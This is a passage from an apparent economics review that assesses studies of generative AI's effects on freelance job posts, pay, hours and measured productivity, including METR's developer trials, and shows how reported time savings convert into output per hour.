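### Job posts for writing and coding

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, studied about 1.4 million job posts on a large freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They used an algorithm to group the posts by the skills that clients asked for. They treated three groups as AI-susceptible (writing, engineering, and software, app and web development) and compared them with "manual-intensive" jobs in data entry, audio services and video services.

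Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for susceptible jobs fell by 21% relative to posts for the comparison jobs. Posts for both kinds fell, by about 30% for susceptible jobs and 12% for the others, according to averages in a 2024 working paper by Demirci and colleagues. The number of posts was therefore about 70% of its earlier level for susceptible jobs and 88% for the others, and 0.70 ÷ 0.88 is about 0.79, a relative fall of 21%.

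| Posts relative to manual-intensive jobs | Main estimate | Synthetic difference-in-differences | Total posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All susceptible jobs | −21% | −16% | −17% |
| Writing | −30% | −24% | −29% |
| Software, app and web development | −21% | −15% | −13% |
| Engineering | −10% | −8% | −20% |

The last column is a simple double difference, calculated from each category's share of all posts. It differs from the main estimate because the main regression weights every country and category equally, so a country with two posts a week counts as much as one with two hundred. The fall in writing is large by every method, but the software figure depends more on the weighting.

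The overall estimate is also less certain than the number of posts suggests, because the comparison involves only six categories of job. Allowing for that, the 95% interval runs from about −2% to −36%. The comparison group is not fully resistant to AI either, since chatbots can help with some data entry, which would make the estimated falls too small.

The researchers also studied image generators, several of which became available in mid-2022. Relative to the same comparison jobs, posts fell by 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling.

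None of these figures measures output per hour. The platform data don't record hours worked, and as few as a quarter of the posts led to a hire. Clients who stopped posting may have written the text themselves with ChatGPT, in which case the relevant productivity is their own, or they may have decided to do without the text.

The remaining posts also changed. Among clients who posted both before and after the release, maximum budgets rose by 5.7% and bids per post by 8.6% in susceptible categories, relative to other categories. The number of skills requested rose by 0.5% in the working paper and by 2.2% in the later results reported in The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. If clients used a chatbot for their simplest jobs instead of posting them, the average budget would rise even if nobody paid more for the same job.

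### What clients and freelancers did instead

Companies' spending data show part of what replaced the freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. More than half of the companies that paid freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later. Among the companies that had relied most on these marketplaces, each $1 drop in spending on them was accompanied by only $0.03 more spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The increase was $0.30 among a group that had relied on them somewhat less.

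Stevens does not observe output, so the $0.03 implies an enormous saving only if we assume that the AI tools produced the same work. The figure leaves out other AI suppliers and the time employees spend using the tools. Stevens also sorted companies by their freelance spending in a quarter that forms part of the baseline. A company that had hired freelancers for a single large project would fall into the most reliant group and then cut its freelance spending even without AI. Including such companies makes AI look like a cheaper replacement than it is.

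*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the supply of labour in susceptible markets fell less than demand did, so more freelancers competed for each job. Some moved into programming, especially those who already had good ratings and earned more per bid. This suggests that ChatGPT helped people do work they had not done before, a gain in ability that a study of speed on familiar tasks would miss. However, these moves do not show how fast freelancers worked in either their old field or programming.

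### Translators and web developers

Freelancers in two occupations susceptible to AI can have opposite experiences. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) followed individual freelancers on another platform from May 2022 to October 2023, excluding the two months around ChatGPT's release. It matched translators and web developers with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings, and compared how many jobs each group accepted.

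Translators accepted 9.0% fewer jobs relative to the designers, and their estimated earnings fell by 29.7%. Web developers accepted 6.4% more jobs, and their estimated earnings rose by 66.5%.

The earnings percentages are unreliable. In about four months out of five, a typical freelancer in the data accepted no job in their main field. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have added a constant, usually 1, to earnings before taking logs. With so many zeros, the percentages then depend on whether earnings are recorded in dollars or cents. If the rise for web developers came entirely from more months with work, switching from dollars to cents would turn the 66.5% into about 140%. The researchers' alternative method, which builds a weighted comparison group, also gives smaller effects, with earnings rising 23% for web developers and falling 15% for translators.

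The gain for web developers may also come from a decline among construction designers. Qiao and colleagues compared 13 occupations with the designers, and ten gained. Photographers had the largest gain in number of jobs, at 24%, although a chatbot seems unlikely to bring them so much work. With photographers as the comparison, web developers would have lost about 14% of their jobs, which is close to Demirci and colleagues' result for software. The losses in translation and writing are more convincing because they appear even in comparison with construction designers, against whom most occupations gained.

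#### A turning point as AI improves

Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which AI lowers freelancers' costs but also lets clients do without them. Freelancers each choose how much work to offer, knowing that more work lowers the price. Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, *c* the cost of a unit of work without AI, and S(*a*) the strength of demand for freelancers, which falls as AI improves. Each freelancer then does an amount of work proportional to

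S(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*

At first, the fall in cost outweighs the loss of demand, so better AI brings freelancers more work. The turning point comes when a small improvement in AI reduces demand by as much as it reduces cost. After that, each further improvement reduces their work. According to the researchers, translation had already passed this point when ChatGPT arrived, but web development had not.

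Suppose S(*a*) = 100 − 50*a*² and *c* = 40. Work per freelancer rises by 13% as the share of tasks AI can do grows from zero to 40%, then falls back to its original level at 80% and to 17% below that level when AI can do everything. But the cost of a unit of work in this model falls throughout. If that cost consists of the freelancer's time, productivity therefore rises on both sides of the turning point. When AI can do 80% of the tasks, output per hour is five times as high as it was originally, although each freelancer does no more work than before.

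To test the idea, the researchers also estimated the effect of GPT-4's release in March 2023. Four of the ten occupations that had gained work after ChatGPT's release, including financial planning and contract law, lost some after GPT-4's, but none of these losses in job numbers is statistically significant at the 5% level. As the model predicts, no occupation that had first lost work later gained it, but this is a weak test because only three had lost work.

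Qiao and colleagues call the gains in web development a "productivity effect", but they infer it from how many jobs developers accept and how much they earn. A developer who accepts 6% more jobs may work faster, work longer hours or take smaller jobs. Translators who accept fewer jobs may still do the remaining ones much faster.

### Earnings in exposed occupations

Studies of whole occupations include employees, who do many kinds of task under longer contracts. Chen and colleagues compared American occupations whose exposure to language models was above the median with less exposed ones. They used synthetic difference-in-differences, which reweights the less exposed occupations so that together they match each exposed occupation's path before ChatGPT.

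Average weekly earnings, in 2010 prices, rose by $89 more in exposed occupations, while the effect on unemployment was close to zero. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI made workers more productive and so more valuable to employers, who raised pay because they could not quickly find more people with the right skills.

A change in the survey may explain part of the rise. Until April 2024, the data listed everyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning $2,884. Since then, they have listed these people at the average for the top 3% of earners. The change affects exposed occupations more because they pay more, and their earnings rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025. If 5% of workers in an occupation were above the limit and their recorded earnings jumped by $1,500, the occupation's average would rise by $75, or about $50 in 2010 prices, without anyone getting a raise. The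 researchers mention the new rule but don't describe any correction for it.

Even a real increase in average pay would be only indirect evidence about output per hour, because the average can also rise when the mix of workers changes.

### Danish workers who adopted chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, compared workers who used AI chatbots with workers who did not in 11 exposed occupations. They linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to official monthly records of pay and hours. By June 2024, the estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, extended the records to December 2024, covering two full years after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out effects larger than 2%.

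Workers chose whether to adopt chatbots, so this comparison has the self-selection problem that sorting tasks by whether AI can do them avoids. Adopters earned about 4% more than similar non-adopters, or 9% more if their employers encouraged chatbot use, but those gaps existed before ChatGPT. The researchers also found no effect when they used only differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, which depend less on a worker's own career prospects.

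Productivity can rise without a detectable effect on pay. In the 2025 version, users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working time, and Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that workers received only 3–7% of productivity gains as higher earnings. At those rates, pay would rise by about 0.1–0.2%, far too little for the study to detect.

Recorded hours can also fail to show the gain. In the later survey, 85% of users said they spent saved time on other tasks. An employee who saves one hour in a 37-hour week and fills it with other useful work still records 37 hours, although output per hour has risen. The survey is some evidence of higher productivity, but it relies on workers' own estimates of the time they save, and the pay records don't show whether those estimates are right.

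Humlum and Vestergaard also examined whether companies that encouraged chatbot use employed fewer early-career workers. The share of these workers in exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The confidence intervals allow a fall of at most a third of a point at encouraging workplaces, which account for 43% of the total, so chatbot use there could explain at most about 0.14 points of the decline. This rules out a large direct effect of adoption, but it doesn't rule out that companies stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

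### How falling demand and stable pay can coexist

Most of these results could occur at once in a single company. Suppose an employee works 37 hours a week, and the company buys another 5 hours of writing from a freelancer. With a chatbot, the employee does the writing in one hour and saves an hour on her other tasks. The company drops the freelancer, and the employee's hours and pay stay the same. If quality is unchanged, the company gets the same output from 37 hours of work instead of 42, a 14% rise in output per hour. A study of job posts would record the lost freelance work and a study of employees' pay would record no change, but neither would measure the rise in productivity.

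Demirci and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues also cover less than a year after ChatGPT's release, in freelance markets where clients can stop buying at any time. In late 2021, freelance marketplaces received only 0.66% of the spending in Stevens's data, so even a steep fall there could have little effect on total employment.

AI can also raise a worker's output while reducing demand for that same person's work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, points out that earlier research mostly treated workers as experiencing one effect or the other. A freelance writer who uses ChatGPT may finish each article sooner and still receive fewer orders.

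The American and Danish results on pay are harder to reconcile. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation misses any benefit that both groups receive. If AI led employers to want more accountants and they raised every accountant's pay by 5%, a comparison of occupations would detect the increase but the Danish comparison would not. However, the exposed Danish occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of the country's total earnings and hours, so there is no sign of a large increase in Denmark. The remaining difference may come from differences between the two labour markets, the change in the American survey, or economic conditions unrelated to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) raises the last problem for employment too, since a general downturn, rather than AI, can reduce hiring in exposed occupations.

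## From a relative change to a productivity figure

Pay and job counts are poor guides to output per hour. The time a task takes is a better guide, but converting a change in time into a productivity figure takes several steps, each with its own assumption. The ALEKS estimate for college students, a 26.9% fall in time on word problems by late 2025, can serve as an example if we treat the students as workers whose employer wanted only the answers.

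### From time to tasks per hour

A worker who needs 26.9% less time per task does in 0.731 hours what used to take an hour. The worker therefore completes 1 ÷ 0.731 = 1.37 times as many tasks per hour, a productivity gain of 37%. The 95% interval for the fall in time, 19.0% to 34.2%, corresponds to a productivity gain of 23% to 52%.

The percentage fall in time and the percentage gain in output are nearly equal when they are small, but a large fall in time means a much larger gain in output. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task "55.8% faster". They took 55.8% less time, which corresponds to 126% more tasks per hour.

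This step assumes that quality stays the same. If each answer were worth 10% less to the employer, the gain would be 23% instead of 37%. It also assumes that total time fell as much as average log time did. In the earlier example in which students paste about one problem in nine into a chatbot, the regression shows a 27% fall, but total time falls by only 10.6%, so output per hour rises by 12%.

### The share of working hours

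Most jobs also include other tasks. If tasks like these fill 30% of working hours, the time needed for the whole job falls by 0.30 × 26.9%, or about 8%, and output per hour rises by about 9%. This assumes that AI does not affect the other 70% and that workers use the freed time for the same mix of work. Even if AI did the susceptible tasks instantly, total time would fall by only 30%.

The estimated gain depends on whether researchers measure the 30% before or after AI arrives. If word problems fill 30 of every 100 hours after AI has made them quicker, the same problems would have taken 41 hours without it. The whole job would have taken 111 hours, so the gain is 11%, not 9%. The difference grows with the size of the effect.

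Coding agents are an extreme case. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, discusses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the same work would take 56% as long, and output per hour would rise by 78%. Kwa estimates that researchers' total output more than doubled, provided that the code is as good and concise as before, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

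### The effect per use

The 26.9% is an average over all attempts, including those without AI. Suppose students used AI for half of their attempts, and the other half took as long as before. For the average change in log time to be −0.312, the change in attempts with AI must be −0.624. Since *e* to the power −0.624 is 0.536, each use cuts the time by about 46%. If students used AI for only a quarter of attempts, each use would cut the time by 71%.

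The 26.9% effect of availability applies to the hours people spend on all susceptible tasks, while the 46% effect per use applies only to the hours they would have spent on the tasks they now do with AI. Multiplying 46% by the full 30% of hours would give a saving of 14%, which is too high unless people use AI every time they do a susceptible task.

The main task comparisons lack most of these inputs, so the figures of half of all attempts and 30% of working hours are assumptions. ALEKS does not record AI use, Rismanchian and colleagues do not report what share of study time goes to word problems, and the GitHub and freelance studies have no data on hours.

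### Office workers whose software recorded their use

The experiment on Microsoft 365 Copilot provides more of the inputs, because the software recorded both how long people worked in each program and when they used the AI. Access to Copilot saved workers 1.3 hours of email a week. On average, they used it in 41% of the weeks.

Dillon and colleagues also estimated the saving for regular users, defined as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They used the random assignment rather than comparing these people directly with everyone else, which would have brought back self-selection. In effect, they divided the 1.3 hours by the increase in regular use that access caused. The result is a saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of email time, which implies that access turned about 36% of workers into regular users.

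This calculation attributes the whole saving to regular users. If people who used Copilot in, say, 40% of the weeks also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high. More than 90% of workers with access used it at least once, and dividing the saving by that share would give about 1.4 hours. An "effect per use" therefore depends heavily on what counts as use.

In a 40-hour week, 1.3 hours is about 3% of working time. Output per hour would rise by about 3% if workers used that time as productively as the rest of the week. However, the researchers detected no change in the number of documents workers completed, or in the time they spent in meetings or in Word. The average also may not apply elsewhere, since use ranged from 6% of weeks at one company to 75% at another.

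### Experiments with set tasks

The largest gains appear in experiments where researchers choose the task. In early 2023, Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned they could use it for the second.

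The control group took 27 minutes on the second task. People with access to ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and graders who did not know who had access rated their texts 18% higher. At equal quality, 40% less time means 67% more texts per hour. The higher grades add to this gain, but by an unknown amount, because an 18% higher grade does not necessarily make a text worth 18% more to an employer.

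About 80% of people with access used ChatGPT, as did 10–20% of the control group. Dividing the 11 minutes by the difference in use, 60 to 70 percentage points, gives a saving of roughly 16 to 18 minutes per use. Most users barely changed ChatGPT's output, and those who said they had edited it spent an average of 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting it in.

Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real work because their tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well. A short prompt could describe each one, and none required knowledge of a particular company. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that generative AI speeds up writing and coding in laboratory experiments, but that these experiments often lack realism and better quality isn't guaranteed.

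#### Newer models

The ALEKS ramp combines growing use of AI with better models. An experiment can separate the two by assigning the model. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 language models or none. Tasks took about 8% less time for each year later that a model was released. The reduction was 10.7% for analysis and writing. For tasks that also required other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the reduction was 4.8% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so they had to do much of that work themselves, like students who must draw a graph on ALEKS.

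Some of the 8% may be the effect of having any AI at all. Merali gave workers without AI a model date of November 2022, earlier than the dates of the real models. With that coding, a single fitted line would slope downwards even if all 13 models saved the same amount of time.

Newer models did not improve the quality of what people submitted. On analytical tasks, the best models working alone earned average grades above 6 out of 7, but people using AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. Comparing times would not measure this lost quality.

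Merali also estimates that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), the gain in output per minute on those tasks (175%) and labour's share of costs (57%). Merali extrapolates the 175% from a measured gain of 81%, assuming that tasks become 8% quicker each year for five years.

The result depends heavily on the choice of shares. A 175% gain in output per minute means the same output takes 64% less time. If the mix of work stays the same, costs fall by 0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57, or about 7%, and productivity rises by about 8%. A 20% rise would require people to shift much of their work towards the tasks that AI speeds up.

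### Trials and rollouts at work

Between 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen software developers early access to GitHub Copilot. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. If their hours did not change, they spent 21% less time per pull request.

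The 26% is the gain among developers who used Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails months later. At that level of adoption, the whole group's output would rise by only about 11%. Walsh reports in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that output rose by 27–39% among recent hires and junior developers and by 8–13% among senior ones. The researchers could not inspect the code, so they know little about its quality.

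For commits, the estimated gain among users was 13.6%, with an interval from −6% to +33%. That is less than half the 28–40% that the comparison of Python and R packages gave for Copilot merely being available. Employees and open-source contributors may respond differently, but the gap is another reason to doubt the larger estimate.

#### A rollout without random assignment

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Managers decided who got access and when, within limits on budget and training places. The agents they chose were already more productive, resolving 2.0 chats an hour before they had the assistant, compared with 1.7 among agents who never got it.

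The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, with agents who did not yet have the assistant as the comparison group. Agents with access went from resolving 2.0 chats an hour to 2.5, a rise of 25%. After accounting for general changes over time and for agents' growing experience, the estimated effect was 15%. It was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

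This study measures output per hour directly, which avoids a problem with converting time into output. Support agents often handle several chats at once. An agent who always has two 40-minute chats open finishes three an hour. If AI lets her handle three at once, she finishes 4.5 an hour, even though each chat still takes 40 minutes. The 37% figure for ALEKS would be wrong for this kind of work.

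### METR's trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found a different result for experienced programmers working on their own projects. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, developers could not appear more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code, as can happen in studies that count commits.

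Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), so output per hour fell by 16%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20%. Rush explained to Fortune that developers spent a lot of time cleaning up the AI's code to make it fit the project (Rogelberg, 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*).

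The result applies to a small group of developers who knew their code unusually well, and to the tools of February to June 2025. Coding agents have improved greatly since then. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, the main AI tool in the study, before taking part.

#### Tasks that developers withheld

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Its February 2026 update (METR, 2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include increases in time per task, so AI may have slowed either group down.

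METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

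This kind of withholding can hide most of a gain. Suppose that AI shortens a quarter of developers' work, measured by the time it would take without AI, by 90%, and the rest by 4%. If developers withhold all the tasks in that quarter, the trial shows a 4% saving, although the saving on all their work is about 26%.

Some developers in the trial also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true gain, but the trial provides little evidence of how large that gain is.

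*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the same data to compare kinds of task. The speedup was 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. They made these predictions before learning whether they could use AI, so sorting tasks this way is similar to labelling them as susceptible in advance. The estimates for the whole trial are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance. The analysis also cannot include tasks that developers never submitted.

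The table puts the main results on a single scale. The first figure assumes equal quality, and the figures for office workers and Copilot users assume unchanged hours.

| Study | Who or what got AI | Reported result | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Random people | 40% less time | +67% |
| Dillon and colleagues | Random people | 1.3 hours less email a week | +3% at most, over a 40-hour week |
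| Cui and colleagues | Random people or teams | 26% more pull requests among users | +26% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | People chosen by managers | 15% more chats resolved per hour | +15% |
| Becker and colleagues | Random tasks | 19% more time | −16% |
| METR, returning developers | Random tasks | 18% less time | +22% |
| METR, new developers | Random tasks | 4% less time | +4% |

The rows still measure different things. Noy and Zhang's 67% applies to one kind of writing task, while the 3% applies to a whole working week that contains many tasks AI did not speed up. The figures from Cui and colleagues apply to people who used the tool, while most of the others apply to everyone who had access.

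### What workers report

Surveys can collect the inputs that platforms don't record. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* uses a Korean survey of 5,512 workers on how AI had changed the hours they spent on particular tasks. The average time saving was 11.8% for problem-solving and data analysis and 9.8% for preparing educational materials, but only 1.9% across all 156 tasks. About half of users reported almost no change in their total working time. For a typical user, one task accounted for about 70% of the time saved.

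The survey can also be used to convert the effect of using AI into the effect of having it available. People who had used AI at work in the previous week made up 37.4% of the workforce and reported a saving of 3.8%. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 1.4% across the whole workforce.

Workers who saved more time did not report producing more, as the correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008. They may still have become more productive, because someone who produces the same output in 5% less working time is about 5% more productive during that time. But if they spend the saved time on breaks at work, their paid hours stay the same, and official statistics will show no gain. Errors in people's estimates would also weaken any correlation.

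Technical workers report much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and others. Their median estimates were that AI made their work three times as fast but 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question.

The speedup from AI can exceed the gain in value when people take on tasks they would not have done without it. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis. She now spends 30 hours on it, at the same speed as before, and 10 hours using AI to build data dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she seems three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as 20 hours of analysis, the value of her work has risen by 25%. Counting all 90 hours assumes that she would have built the dashboards without AI.

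Even the estimates of value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. In the 2025 trial, developers' estimates differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points.

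### What the task comparison adds and what it gives up

A task comparison does not require anyone to work without AI. Students on ALEKS did not have to volunteer, and they could not withhold the word problems they most wanted to paste into a chatbot. The platform recorded their times during normal use, so the researchers did not have to rely on anyone's memory. They could also use records going back to 2015 and follow the change for almost three years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the experiments reviewed in *When the Scaffold Stays On* lasted between a single session and several months.

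It also captures ordinary use, including the choice not to use AI. Noy and Zhang told people about ChatGPT and had them sign up for it just before the task, so their experiment shows what the tool can do for people who know about it. An average over users and non-users is more relevant for estimating what AI has changed so far.

The drawback of comparing tasks AI can do with tasks it cannot is that researchers don't observe who used AI or for what, and they don't assign AI use at random. When METR randomly chooses which tasks a developer may do with AI, the two sets of tasks differ only by chance, whereas word problems and graph problems differ systematically.

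As AI spreads, both methods have less work done without it to use for comparison, because fewer people are willing to give it up for an experiment and fewer tasks remain that it cannot do. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which the researchers set the tasks. A platform such as ALEKS could ask a random sample of students, right after a problem, whether they had used AI for it. Some would not admit it, but even a rough estimate would be better than assuming that half of them did.
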